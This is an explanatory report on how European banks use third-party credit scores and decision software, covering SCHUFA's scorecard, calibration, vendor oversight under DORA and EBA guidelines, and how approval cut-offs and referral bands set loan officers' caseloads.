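# Third-party credit scoring in European banks and the loan officer's part in the decision

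## How does a loan application become a decision?

Credit scoring means estimating, from data about a person, how likely that person is to repay a loan. Banks across Europe use it to sort applications for consumer credit, and they buy some of their scores and software from outside firms. Credit reference agencies, such as SCHUFA in Germany, keep records on consumers and sell scores to lenders. Software companies sell programs that turn scores into decisions. Banks also build their own tools, and those that the European Central Bank interviewed in 2025 mostly build their AI scoring models themselves. Many banks say that a loan officer, the employee who decides on an application or recommends a decision, still makes the decision, at least in doubtful cases. Whether this is true depends a lot on what happens to an application before an officer sees it.

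### What goes into the file

Suppose a customer wants to borrow 10,000 euros for a used car. She can fill in a form on the bank's website or go to a branch, where a front-desk adviser fills it in with her. Either way, the bank collects the same data, including her income, rent and existing debts. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ (2026), in *Automated Credit Advice for Retail Customers*, asked bankers and consumer advisers in Germany how this step works. The entries must be consistent, so an applicant who doesn't own a home must enter her rent or explain why she pays none. The software regularly uses a lump sum for everyday living costs instead of the household's actual spending, although applicants are asked about unusual costs such as school fees. Consumer advice centres object to the lump sums because some people live on much less than others.

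Information that has no field in the application tends to be left out. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow et al., 2025) quotes a banker who complained that online applications have no free-text box, so the bank may never learn the customer's full situation. An adviser who meets the customer in person can make up for some of this. Advisers catch input errors and sometimes find debts the customer overlooked, such as buy-now-pay-later purchases. They also pick up soft information, meaning knowledge about a borrower that is not in the data fields.

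The bank then adds the data it already holds. For an existing customer, this is mainly the account history of income, spending and past transactions. The software can often also read the applicant's account transactions directly if she consents.

The bank buys the bureau score from a credit reference agency, which calculates it. SCHUFA's current version has been in use since 17 March 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz*. The news report *Bericht: Schufa nutzt weitere Scores neben neuem Hauptscore* states that SCHUFA delivers it about 300,000 times a week. A bank can also buy data about a consumer instead of the finished score. dpa-AFX reports that a few large customers receive figures such as the number and total value of a consumer's loans and feed these into their own risk models.

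Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ note that at some banks, any negative bureau entry or a score that is too low rules out both new and existing customers. When a broker sends in the application, some banks check the bureau first and go no further if they find a negative entry.

### From points to a probability

If the application passes the earlier checks, it goes to the scoring engine, the software that turns an applicant's data into a score or a probability of default (PD). The PD is the estimated chance that the borrower will fail to repay within a set period, often a year.

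The simplest scoring engine is a scorecard. MathWorks, a mathematical software company, defines it as a lookup table that maps a borrower's characteristics to points, whose total is the credit score. SCHUFA's new score comes from a scorecard whose table anyone can read. Points for twelve criteria add up to a score between 100 and 999.

SCHUFA adds up points for twelve criteria. The car buyer has no payment default on record, which earns her the maximum of 264 points for that criterion. Her oldest bank contract is ten years old, which earns her 49 points. One company outside the banking sector has made a credit inquiry about her in the past year, and SCHUFA gives 99 points for zero or one such inquiry. These three criteria give her 412 points, to which SCHUFA adds her points for the other nine.

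Suppose she had left a phone bill unpaid through several reminders, the phone company reported it, and she settled it last month. Her points for payment history drop from 264 to 100, so if her full score was 800, it is now 636. Under the class limits in mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, she falls from "excellent" (776 and above) past "good" and "acceptable" to "sufficient" (below 642). While the bill was unpaid she had no score, because when a default is open, SCHUFA tells the lender only that it exists.

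The points are based on statistics and can look odd if read as marks for good conduct. SCHUFA's table gives 18 points to a person with no bank contract, but only 12 to a person whose first contract is one year old. A score depends on the table as well as the person. The consumer federation vzbv (2026) reports that after the changeover in March, some consumers told German advice centres that their scores had fallen, sometimes markedly, without any apparent change in their behaviour.

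Points of this kind usually come from logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates from past loans how much each characteristic raises or lowers the odds of repayment. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, describes it as common in credit assessment and relatively easy to follow, and CRIF, another agency active in Germany, uses it too. The method works with the logarithm of the odds, and on that scale the separate contributions simply add. A scorecard is the same sum in more convenient units:

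score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

Here the odds are the number of borrowers who repay for each one who doesn't. The documentation of toad, a software package for building scorecards, gives a textbook example in which a score of 600 means odds of 50 to 1 and every additional 20 points doubles the odds. The factor is then 20 / ln 2, or about 28.9, and the offset is about 487. The PD equals 1 / (1 + odds).

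| Score | Odds of repayment | PD |
|---|---|---|
| 620 | 100 to 1 | 1.0% |
| 600 | 50 to 1 | 2.0% |
| 580 | 25 to 1 | 3.8% |
| 560 | 12.5 to 1 | 7.4% |
| 540 | 6.25 to 1 | 13.8% |

A 20-point drop therefore raises the PD much more near the bottom of the table than near the top. Dropping from 620 to 600 adds one percentage point, while dropping from 560 to 540 adds more than six. (These figures do not apply to SCHUFA's points, which use a different scale.) An empty field can also affect the score, since MathWorks's software has an option that gives missing values their own row and points in the scorecard.

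A machine-learning model also learns from past loans, but it need not produce a table of points that a person can add up. Gradient boosting, a common type, builds many small decision trees one after another, fitting each to the errors of the earlier trees, and adds up their results. This lets it pick up combinations, for instance that a recent change of job matters more for someone with heavy debts, but no single row shows how many points an applicant lost for changing jobs.

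In a rule-based system, by contrast, people write the if-then rules, such as "if the applicant has an open default, decline." Outsiders can't always easily tell which kind of system a bank has. The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) lists credit scoring among banks' uses of AI and reports that 92% of EU banks use AI for some purpose. The bank managers whom Züger and colleagues interviewed described simpler rule-based algorithms and no machine learning. Both accounts may be right, since banks differ. "Rule-based" also seems to describe the software that issues the recommendation better than it describes the bureau score that the software uses, which is a statistical product even when the rules around it are simple.

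### Green, yellow, red

That software, the decision engine, applies the bank's rules and cut-offs to the score and returns approve, refer or decline. A cut-off is the score or PD at which the answer changes, and the bank's management chooses it. Suppose a bank using the textbook scale approves from 600 points upward and declines below 560. A car buyer with 575 points has a PD of about 4.5% and falls in the referral band between the two cut-offs, so her application goes to a person. Another bank could approve her at the same PD without human review. SCHUFA responds to critics of its scores by arguing that lenders decide by their own internal criteria.

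In Germany, bank staff often see the three answers as a traffic light. Züger and colleagues put this scheme together from expert interviews on consumer loans of up to about one million euros. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the system has reached no clear recommendation, so the front desk passes the case to a risk analyst, who assesses it individually. The bank calls this the four-eyes principle because a second person has to look at the case before the bank answers.

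Front-desk advisers have much less power than analysts. They talk to the customer and look after the application, but *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), from the same project, reports that they have effectively no discretion when the result is a clear green or red. When it is yellow, they can add a recommendation, but it does not bind the analyst. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (HIIG, 2025), the Berlin institute's English summary of the research, describes the front-desk role as mainly advisory and coordinating.

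Risk analysts receive the automated rating along with all the other information the bank has on the applicant. They can approve a loan despite a poor rating or refuse one despite a good rating. Going against the system's recommendation in this way is called an override.

An adviser who sees that a case does not fit the data fields can sometimes bypass the lights by starting a manual process. One adviser told the Berlin researchers about a man close to retirement who had accepted a severance offer. He could repay a loan, because his pension was to begin in ten months and the severance pay would easily last until then. But the data fields showed no income, so the automated system would have rejected him. Human knowledge can also work against the customer. The same adviser had heard colleagues in the credit department turn down a sound client because another borrower in the same industry had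 once defaulted.

A red light normally stands, and someone at a higher level reviews it only if front-desk staff spot an exception or the customer explicitly asks for a review.

### Four arrangements with one name

"Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for a person's part in an automated process. In lending, it can refer to at least four arrangements, which differ greatly in how much the person decides.

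- An officer decides every case. The score lies in the file along with the payslips and the account history, and the officer weighs them and reaches a result. No loan goes out, and no refusal either, without this step.
- An officer decides only the referred cases. This is the yellow light. The officer's judgment may be thorough, but it extends only to the applications in the referral band, and the cut-offs fix how many those are.
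- An officer confirms the system's answer. A person handles the application and releases the result, yet the result was settled beforehand. Front-desk staff are roughly in this position when the light is green or red.
- A person becomes involved only if the customer asks. The automated answer goes out and remains in force unless the applicant objects, which she has to know she can do.

One bank can use several of these arrangements at the same time. Under the traffic-light scheme, an analyst makes their own assessment of a customer with a yellow light, while an adviser simply tells a customer with a green light that the loan is approved. A customer with a red light may get a second look if she insists. The bank could correctly say that an employee was involved in all three cases.

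A loan decision can be fully automated even when the customer applies through an adviser at a branch. Many German banks, including most cooperative banks, arrange consumer loans for a partner bank and use that bank's software. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ found that the local bank has no influence over the software and that the processing and the credit decision are fully automated, so the adviser enters the data but has no say in the outcome.

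One arrangement can also gradually turn into another without anyone changing the rules. An officer who decides every case needs time to read each file. When there are more applications to decide in the same time, the quickest way to get through them is to accept the system's answer wherever nothing looks wrong. The officer still signs every decision but is then mostly confirming the software's answer. This explanation is plausible, but no known study has measured how officers in European banks review scores as their caseload changes.

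## What do banks buy from scoring vendors, and how do they connect it?

The banks that the European Central Bank (ECB) interviewed in 2025 had mostly built their own AI scoring models but still bought parts from outside. A bank without a modelling team may have to buy much more.

### How common are bought-in models?

The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) is a set of slides about three-to-four-hour meetings with each of 13 banks from nine European countries. The banks received the questions beforehand, and the ECB sent no further questionnaires. The slides present the answers as the banks' own account, not as a supervisory assessment.

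Ten of the 13 banks used AI for credit scoring. Nine of them developed their scoring models in-house, and none of the nine bought one or used one through a partnership. The chart on sourcing omits the tenth bank. The ECB links in-house development to the banks' existing modelling skills, the particular data of each loan portfolio and confidentiality.

But "in-house" can include much bought material. The banks' own solutions often relied on external risk engines, data or open-source libraries. The ECB doesn't define "risk engine", which could mean a scoring engine or a decision engine. A bank that feeds SCHUFA's figures into its own model would presumably count as an in-house developer.

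The slides also mention partnerships with specialised vendors and "model-as-a-service", where the vendor runs the model and the bank pays to use it. These examples may not concern credit, because the passage covers scoring and fraud detection together and the only two partnerships on the chart are for fraud detection. For credit scoring, the ECB reports only that an outside firm occasionally operates the platform for a model the bank built.

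According to the ECB, the ten scoring banks make up about 67% of the significant institutions (the large banks it supervises directly) that report using AI for credit scoring in production. That implies about fifteen such banks, though this total is not in the slides. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), an ECB newsletter article on the same workshops, mentions 2024 data from 110 significant institutions. If the 67% refers to that group, about one in seven of them had AI credit scoring in production.

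This is far below the usual figures for AI in banking. The EBA's 92% includes any bank that uses AI for anything, as does the figure of more than 85% of large banks given by Machado, an ECB representative, in *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (2026). The EBA also found that 55% of surveyed banks use general-purpose or agentic AI in processes that involve customers. But none of the workshop banks used generative AI for credit scoring, citing development time, cost and trustworthiness.

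Even the "one in seven" figure depends on what a bank calls AI. Singh and colleagues note that it was unclear whether logistic regression, the usual method behind scorecards, counts as AI under the EU's AI Act. The consultancy iason reports that the ECB has proposed generally keeping such models out of the Act's high-risk category. A bank that uses a logistic scorecard may therefore report no AI scoring, whether it built or bought the scorecard.

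Singh and colleagues also warn against generalising from 13 banks to the whole sector. The risk seems greatest for small savings banks, which may lack the modellers and the many past loans that a large bank has. No known survey measures how often smaller European banks buy their scoring models.

### What vendors sell

The bureau score is the simplest product to buy. The bank only has to identify the applicant, but it has no say in the criteria or the points.

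SCHUFA is replacing this product with a new score that takes over from six industry scores, including one each for banks, savings banks and cooperative banks. SCHUFA reports that around 25% of the companies that used the industry scores have switched, among them eight of its 100 largest score customers. It expects about half of all customers, and 25 of the largest 100, to have switched by the end of 2026. A bank generally has to notify its supervisor and obtain approval before it switches, so SCHUFA allows a transition period until the end of 2028. This requirement probably arises because some banks use the bureau score in the models that calculate their required capital, and they can't make major changes to those models without approval.

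Because the changeover is slow, a customer may see SCHUFA's new score while her bank's software still uses the old one. SCHUFA advertises that consumers and companies now see the same score, which should let her talk to her bank adviser on an equal footing, but they see the same score only if her bank has switched.

SCHUFA chose the twelve criteria in its public table from about 250 candidates, according to BIIA, a trade association for business information companies. They include how long a person has lived at their current address and any instalment loans from the past twelve months, according to the expatriate guide Expatica. SCHUFA says that age, origin, gender and name play no part, the consumer finance site Biallo reports. These details don't explain how a customer's bank uses the score.

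Banks can also buy a decision engine, which can come without any score or lending policy. The bank's staff then enter their own rules and cut-offs. CRIF sells one called StrategyOne, and the credit reference company Experian sells one called PowerCurve. If a refusal looks wrong, the bank can check which of its own rules produced it.

A bank can also commission a model, which the vendor's analysts fit to the bank's past loans. The bank may run this model on its own computers. A hosted model stays with the vendor, and the bank sends the vendor data for each application. The vendor may have trained the hosted model on loans from many lenders. That helps a bank that has had few defaults, but the other lenders' customers may differ from the bank's.

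Some vendors sell categorised account data instead of a score. Tink, a Swedish company owned by Visa, sorts an applicant's transactions into categories such as salary, rent and loan instalments. A sorting mistake can be hard to notice later. If the software counts a monthly transfer from the applicant's parents as salary, the scoring engine receives an income that is too high, and the loan officer may see only the total.

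### From the contract to the first live score

Suppose the car buyer's bank decides to use a hosted model. The first step is usually data mapping, which means matching the bank's data fields to the model's inputs. The bank may store household income when the vendor requires the applicant's own income. A zero in the rent field may mean that she owns her home, or that nobody filled in the field. Such errors often produce no warning, and the model still returns a plausible score based on the wrong facts.

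The bank then tests the model on past loans, say 20,000 from two or three years ago. It gives the model only what the bank knew on the day of each application, then compares the scores with how the loans turned out. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who repaid has a higher score than a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Some banks use the Gini coefficient instead, which is 2 × AUC − 1, so an AUC of 0.75 corresponds to a Gini of 0.5.

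This test covers only applicants the bank lent to, because the bank doesn't know how those it refused would have repaid. If the new model would approve many people whom the old one declined, past loans offer little evidence about them, and adding more such loans to the test wouldn't fix this.

A model can rank borrowers well and still give wrong probabilities of default. If it gave every borrower half the true probability, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same. The bank therefore calibrates the model, which means adjusting its probabilities to the default rates of the bank's own borrowers.

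Suppose the vendor uses the textbook scale described earlier, on which 600 points mean odds of repayment of 50 to 1. At this bank, past borrowers with 600 points repaid at odds of only 33 to 1, a default rate of about 3%. The correction on that scale is

factor × ln(50 / 33) = 28.9 × 0.416 ≈ 12 points

If the gap is the same at other scores, the bank deducts 12 points from everyone's score and leaves the vendor's model unchanged. The car buyer's 575 points become 563, and her PD rises from about 4.5% to 6.7%. With the cut-offs from the earlier example (approve from 600, decline below 560), her application still goes to a person, but it is now only 3 points above the cut-off for refusal. Applicants with 600 to 611 points before the correction move from approval to referral, and those with 560 to 571 move from referral to refusal.

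Next, the bank can run the new model alongside the old one. Both score the same applications, but only the old model affects the result. If the two lead to different answers in 100 of 1,000 cases, staff can examine those 100. They may find a mapping error, or a group of customers whom one of the models handles badly. Checking predictions against repayment takes longer, because a one-year PD needs a year of payment data. Where the old model leads to a refusal, the bank usually doesn't learn whether the new one was right.

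Most banks with AI scoring in the ECB's sample replaced or supplemented their older tools in this gradual way, often using both kinds of model side by side for at least an initial period. The ECB reports that banks saw using both as extra assurance that they could explain results, while the AI model made predictions more accurate. A bank that keeps both models needs a rule for cases where they disagree. It could refer all of these cases to a loan officer, but that would increase officers' caseloads.

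Once the model is live, the bank's system sends the vendor a request for each application, usually while the customer or adviser waits. The response for the car buyer might contain the following.

| Part of the response | Example | What the bank does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 575 points | Applies its calibration and then its cut-offs |
| Reason codes | High loan instalments; short time in current job | Uses them to explain the result |
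| Model version | 3.2 | Can later identify which model produced the score |
| Reference number and time | One entry per request | Links the response to the application |

The bank logs the response with the data it sent and the final decision. If a customer disputes a refusal a year later, their account and bureau records will have changed, so the bank may be unable to reconstruct the decision without the original inputs. It also needs the model version, because otherwise it may test the complaint on the wrong model.

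### When the model ages or the service fails

None of the banks in the ECB's sample let a model continue learning after deployment. A model can still get worse, because the applicants or the economy change around it. Modellers call this drift. One common check is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the current share of applicants in each score band with the share when the bank introduced the model:

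PSI = Σ (current share − original share) × ln(current share / original share)

Suppose 10% of applicants originally fell in the decline band, 20% in the referral band and 70% in the approve band, and the shares are now 15%, 25% and 60%. The three terms are about 0.020, 0.011 and 0.015, so the PSI is about 0.047. (Banks normally use more bands than this.) By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 indicates little change. Yet officers now receive a quarter more referred cases from the same number of applications, so a bank that watches only the index could miss the increase in their work.

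The index also can't detect a change in how people with the same score repay. To detect that, the bank has to compare predicted defaults with actual ones, which again takes time. Machado expects banks to monitor model performance continuously and to have clear procedures for when a model behaves unexpectedly.

A more immediate problem with a hosted model is that the service can fail. The bank might hold applications until it returns, switch to an older scorecard, or send everything to officers. The last option keeps a person in charge, but officers then have to handle the easy cases as well as the doubtful ones, without their usual score. Few banks in the ECB workshops had explicit fallback procedures for AI failures. Supplier outages are a realistic worry. CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports an ECB finding that around one-fifth of cyber incidents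 at euro zone banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026 originated with outside providers. That figure covers all IT services, and the report doesn't give a separate one for scoring.

### What the bank cannot see

A vendor may treat how its model works as a trade secret. The bank then doesn't know the exact weights, and it may know little about the borrowers whose loans the vendor used for training. It also may not notice when the vendor changes the model. SCHUFA's published table is an exception, but even there the bank can't inspect all the records SCHUFA used to set the points.

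The bank can still test the model from outside. Staff can submit an application twice, changing only the income, and compare the scores. This works well for a scorecard but less well for a machine-learning model, in which the effect of income may depend on time in the current job, existing debt and many other factors. Testing every combination is impractical because even twenty yes-or-no fields allow more than a million different applications.

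Explainability tools are designed to divide an applicant's result among the data fields. A common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. It starts from the average prediction and adds the applicant's data one field at a time. Since a field's effect can depend on which fields came before it, the method averages that effect over all possible orders. The contributions add up exactly to the difference between the applicant's result and the average, and the largest ones can become reason codes. The software usually estimates these values because there are too many orders to calculate. The values describe how the model behaves, but they can't show that a short time in a job causes people to miss payments.

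Most banks in the ECB workshops said they could explain in detail how their AI systems reach results, especially the systems they had developed themselves. Others could name the main risk drivers but not explain the process in detail. Some worked with outside firms to break a result down by data field, so a bank may buy explanations for a model it built itself. The banks had no common definition of explainability, so their answers are hard to compare. Singh and colleagues add that a few banks seemed to lack full transparency about how some of their models reach results.

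In Machado's view, a bank doesn't truly control a model unless it can explain the model's behaviour in terms that are useful for decisions. Having a tool isn't enough to meet this standard, and for a bought model, neither is having the vendor's technical manual. The bank's risk managers, its auditors and the people who approve the model all need to understand it well enough to challenge the vendor.

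To learn more about a vendor's model, a bank can ask for a contract that provides documentation of the training data and known weaknesses, advance notice of each new version, and time to test that version before it goes live. It can also reserve the right to audit the vendor. A small bank may have trouble getting such terms from a large supplier, or lack the specialists to use them. The EBA's 2019 outsourcing guidelines let banks share an audit with other customers of the same vendor and, within limits, rely on certificates from outside auditors. But as Dziennik.pl's *Bank oceni klienta dzięki AI. Algorytm sprawdzi Twoje dochody i historię płatności* points out, a bank must still check whether the cut-offs and data sources suit its own customers, even if the vendor has a certificate.

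In the ECB's chart on external providers, three of the eight banks that answered for credit scoring had not assessed their dependence on these providers. Another three had found no material dependency, and two had found dependencies and were managing them.

A single bank also can't easily find out how many of its competitors use the same supplier. If several banks rely on the same flawed model, an applicant whom one bank wrongly refuses may also be refused by the next. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) describes ECB research on the wider form of this problem. The research found that shared technology can expose banks to common risks even when they use it for different tasks.

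### Which rules cover the supplier?

The bank remains responsible for what it buys. An ECB officer wrote in conference slides that GLC Europe published that a bank cannot outsource responsibility to a vendor or an algorithm. Three overlapping sets of rules turn this principle into duties.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Its definition of information and communication technology (ICT) services includes digital and data services that a supplier provides through ICT systems on an ongoing basis. A hosted scoring model fits this definition well. The bank has to assess the supplier before signing, enter the contract in a register, and agree on matters such as service levels, data locations, help during incidents and grounds for termination.

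DORA's requirements are stricter if the service supports a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, services or legal compliance. The contract must then give the bank rights of access, inspection and audit, and the bank must have a tested exit plan. Whether consumer scoring is critical depends on the bank, but a lender that relies on instalment loans for its income would find it hard to argue that it isn't. These rules also apply to an in-house model that runs in a cloud, because the cloud service is itself an ICT service.

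On 18 September 2026, the EBA published new guidelines on third-party risk for services outside DORA. They will replace the 2019 outsourcing guidelines, which apply until the new ones take effect. The 2019 guidelines concern work that a bank would otherwise do itself. According to Legal 500's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026), the new ones cover any non-ICT service that a supplier provides on a recurrent or ongoing basis to support one of the bank's functions. Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) reports that they deal with checks before signing, subcontractors, audit rights, continuing oversight and exit plans. The start date had not been set in late November because the EBA must first translate the text into all official EU languages. Banks will then have two years to adapt existing contracts that support critical or important functions.

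It is unclear whether a bureau score falls under DORA or the EBA guidelines. The score arrives through a computer connection, which suggests DORA, but the bank is mainly paying for information about a person. The EBA guidelines exclude "market information services", but a score for a private borrower may not qualify, because the examples in the 2019 version were Bloomberg and the large rating agencies, which supply data about markets and companies. Morrison Foerster notes that banks have to judge whether the ICT part of a mixed service is large enough to bring it under DORA. PayTechLaw's *From Outsourcing to Third Party Arrangements*, commenting on the 2025 draft, called separating ICT from non-ICT services practically unmanageable, since most modern services combine the two. The final guidelines make this slightly easier by allowing one register for both regimes, but the bank still has to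 classify each service.

The EBA's guidelines on loan origination, which have applied since June 2021, concern the credit decision more directly. A bank that uses automated models for this decision should understand their methods, data, assumptions and limits. It should be able to trace results, look for bias, and regularly compare predictions with outcomes. These expectations apply no matter who built the model. The AI Act adds further duties. According to Linklaters' summary of an EBA comparison, the EBA found that these duties complement existing banking law and don't contradict it.

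Under the loan-origination guidelines, a bank should also provide for overrides and for escalating difficult cases, and document how it uses a model's output in its decisions. That documentation has to cover the cut-offs, which the bank has to justify even if the vendor suggests them.

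## How are approval thresholds set, and how do they create the caseload?

A bank that has to justify its cut-offs can start with what it earns when a borrower repays and what it loses when one defaults. It can use the same figures to work out which applications are worth an officer's time, and therefore how many cases officers will have to decide.

### The break-even point

Call the profit on a repaid loan m and the loss on a default L. If the probability of default is p, the bank's expected profit is

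(1 − p) × m − p × L

This is positive as long as p is below m / (m + L), the break-even PD. Suppose the 10,000-euro car loan earns the bank 400 euros after funding and running costs if the buyer repays, and loses it 6,000 euros if she defaults. The break-even PD is then 400 / 6,400, or 6.25%. The bank needs 15 borrowers who repay to make up for one who doesn't. On the textbook scale, odds of 15 to 1 correspond to about 565 points.

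The bank could expect to earn about 110 euros from the car buyer at her original score of 575 points and PD of about 4.5%. After the 12-point calibration, her PD was 6.7% and the bank could expect to lose about 30 euros.

Huang, Li and colleagues make the same calculation for a large Chinese bank in *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion*. The bank's loans carried an average interest rate of 8.6% and its funding rate was 3.25%, so it kept 5.35% of a loan that the borrower repaid. If it lost 60% of a loan in default, as the calculation assumes, the break-even PD is 5.35 / 65.35, or about 8%. An officer who knew only that an applicant belonged to a group with a default rate above this would do best to refuse the loan.

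### Why banks choose a different figure

One reason is that a bank must fund part of every loan with its own capital, which costs more than deposits. Under the standardised method for calculating capital requirements, a consumer loan can count at 75% of its amount if the bank's retail lending is diversified enough. In February, the EBA (2026) published guidelines on how banks can demonstrate this. The car loan then counts as 7,500 euros, and a bank that holds capital equal to 12% of that amount needs 900 euros. If this costs the bank an extra 80 euros over the life of the loan, whether or not the borrower repays, the break-even PD falls to (400 − 80) / 6,400, or 5%.

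A bank with limited funds could lend the money to someone else. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) therefore adjusts the cost of refusing a good borrower to account for what the bank expects to earn or lose on an average applicant. If the bank expects to earn 80 euros on the next applicant, it has to expect more than that from the car buyer, which again puts the cut-off at 5%.

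Banks also differ in how much risk they want, and the EBA left this choice to them in its replies to comments on its *Guidelines on Loan Origination and Monitoring* (2020). Some respondents had argued that banks should be free to make riskier loans if the price covers the losses. A higher price does raise the break-even point, to 9.1% if the profit is 600 euros instead of 400. But *Evaluating AI fairness in credit scoring with the BRIO tool* (2024) notes that the interest rate can affect the chance of default, so a bank can't assume that the PD stays the same when it charges more.

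Affordability sets a separate limit. The EBA expects a bank's culture to prevent loans to people who clearly can't afford the payments from the start, even if the loans would be profitable. A low probability of default (PD) doesn't show that an applicant can afford the loan. She may be likely to repay because her parents would step in, even though the instalment is more than she has left each month.

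The cut-off can also affect groups of applicants differently. In the BRIO study, moving it changed both the lender's profit and a measure of the risk of unfair treatment, and a cut-off of around 620 balanced the two well in that case.

The PDs may also be wrong. If the model underestimates every PD by a fifth, an applicant at the 6.25% cut-off really has a PD of 7.8%, and the bank loses an average of 100 euros on each such loan. A stricter cut-off protects against this, but the bank then turns away some applicants who would have been profitable.

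### Why there are two cut-offs

With a single cut-off at a PD of 6.25%, the software would approve an applicant at 6.2% and refuse one at 6.3%, although the bank expects almost no profit or loss from either. An officer who looks into such a case may find something that settles it, but is much less likely to improve on the software's decision when the PD is 0.5% or 30%. Banks therefore usually set two cut-offs, with a referral band between them.

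The best width for this band depends on the cost of a review and on how often the officer corrects an error. Let a be the share of future defaulters whom the officer turns down, b the share of good borrowers whom the officer turns down by mistake, and c the cost of the review. Compared with automatic approval, review avoids some defaults but loses some good customers. It pays when

p > (c + b × m) / (a × L + b × m)

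Compared with automatic refusal, review brings in good customers but also lets through the defaulters whom the officer misses. It pays when

p < ((1 − b) × m − c) / ((1 − b) × m + (1 − a) × L)

These two values of p are the cut-offs. The table gives them for the car loan, assuming officers wrongly refuse 10% of good borrowers. The 15 euros pay for 18 minutes of an officer's time at 50 euros an hour.

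| Cost of a review | Future defaulters the officer turns down | Approve without review below | Refuse without review above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 euros | 30% | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| 30 euros | 30% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| 15 euros | 15% | 5.9% | 6.3% |

Doubling the cost of a review narrows the band only a little. Halving the share of defaulters whom officers catch almost closes it, and if they caught only 10%, no application would be worth reviewing. So the case for a wide band depends mainly on how well officers identify defaulters, which is hard to check without knowing whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

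Officers may also sort cases themselves. In the model that Huang and colleagues use, an officer decides whether an applicant is worth the effort of a closer look. The officer immediately approves applicants from very safe groups or refuses those from risky groups, and examines only the ones in between. The officer sorts them by easily seen labels, such as home ownership. If officers in a European bank did this with yellow cases, an application could reach a person and still get no real examination.

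### Methods for choosing which cases to refer

Computer scientists call the general approach selective classification. A model classifies the cases it can predict well and leaves the others to a person or another procedure. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces research on the trade-off between errors and unclassified cases to a 1970 paper by Chow.

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes several ways to set the thresholds. The designer can assign a penalty to each case the model doesn't classify, as the formulas above do, fix the share of cases the model must classify and minimise its errors on them, or fix a tolerable error rate and have the model classify as many cases as possible. A bank that always refers the most doubtful 25% of applications to its officers is fixing the share. This gives the officers a predictable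 workload, but the bank has to move the cut-offs whenever the mix of applicants changes.

The same paper distinguishes ambiguous cases from cases unlike anything in the model's training data. A referral band picks up only the ambiguous ones. The data fields showed no income for the man with the severance pay, so he would have received a clear refusal. Widening the band slightly might not have helped him, but a separate check for unusual applications might have.

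Learning to defer also considers how well the officer is likely to do. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes the early versions, from 2018 and 2020, as training the predictor and the referral rule together. Two applicants might both have a PD of 5%. One has just changed jobs, and a phone call could clear up whether the new job is permanent. The other has complete records and an income that goes up and down. An officer can probably add more to the first application, but a band based only on PD treats them alike.

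Any of these methods can shift the burden of review onto particular groups. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), applicants from groups that are under-represented in credit data are more likely to receive uncertain predictions. They go to manual review more often, wait longer, and depend more on which officer they get. Manual review may still serve them better than an automatic refusal, but the referral rate doesn't show whether it does because, as *READY or Not* (2026) points out, it doesn't measure what happens to cases after referral.

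### How many minutes does each case get?

A bank might receive 1,200 applications a day and refer 25% of them to its 15 loan officers. Each officer has six hours a day for decisions, after meetings and other work.

- Referred cases: 1,200 × 25% = 300
- Time available: 15 × 6 × 60 = 5,400 minutes
- Time for each case: 5,400 / 300 = 18 minutes

If the bank refers 35% instead, the officers have 420 cases a day and just under 13 minutes for each. To keep 18 minutes for each case, the bank would need 21 officers. If it keeps 15 officers and they still take 18 minutes per case, they finish 300 cases a day and leave 120. After a five-day week, 600 applicants are waiting, which is two days of work for the 15 officers.

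Absences have a similar effect. With three officers off sick, each case gets 14.4 minutes even at the original 25%.

Shorter reviews also affect how wide the band should be. A 13-minute review costs about 11 euros instead of 15, which on its own would justify a slightly wider band. But if hurried officers catch only half as many future defaulters, most of the band is no longer worth reviewing. A bank that widens the band as a precaution can therefore add so many cases that the reviews become too hasty to justify the extra width. How much caseload changes officers' decisions in practice has to be measured.

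Some recent methods make referral depend on the work already waiting. In a model by Saketos and colleagues, a language model answers questions and can pass them to a limited number of experts. The best rule is to refer a question only if the expected cost of a wrong answer is higher than the cost of review, including the delay to other cases. In one version, the cost of clearing a queue of b cases is proportional to b × (b + 1), so adding a case to a queue of nine costs twice as much as adding one to a queue of four. The band of cases referred should therefore narrow as the queue grows, and referral stops when the queue is full.

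The researchers tested their method on simulated data and on mathematical and medical questions, and they assumed that the experts are always right, which loan officers are not. Another obvious objection to using such a rule for credit is that two applicants with identical data could be treated differently because one of them applied on a busy day.

Other work allows for tired reviewers. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a system that decides whether to refer a case based on the case itself and the work the person has already done. It also keeps the human share of the work between a lower and an upper limit. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) argues more generally that an organisation must decide at the same time how much to automate and how to use its limited staff. The people who choose a bank's cut-offs could follow that advice without a learning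 algorithm, by working out how many minutes reviewers would have for each case before they approve the cut-offs.

### How a vendor can change the caseload

The referral rate can rise from 25% to 35% even if the bank doesn't change its cut-offs. Suppose the cut-offs are 600 and 560 points, and the vendor releases a new version of the model that lowers every score by 12 points, as the calibration did in the earlier example. Of the day's 1,200 applicants, 180 move from approval to referral and 60 from referral to refusal. The officers then have 420 cases instead of 300, and under 13 minutes for each instead of 18.

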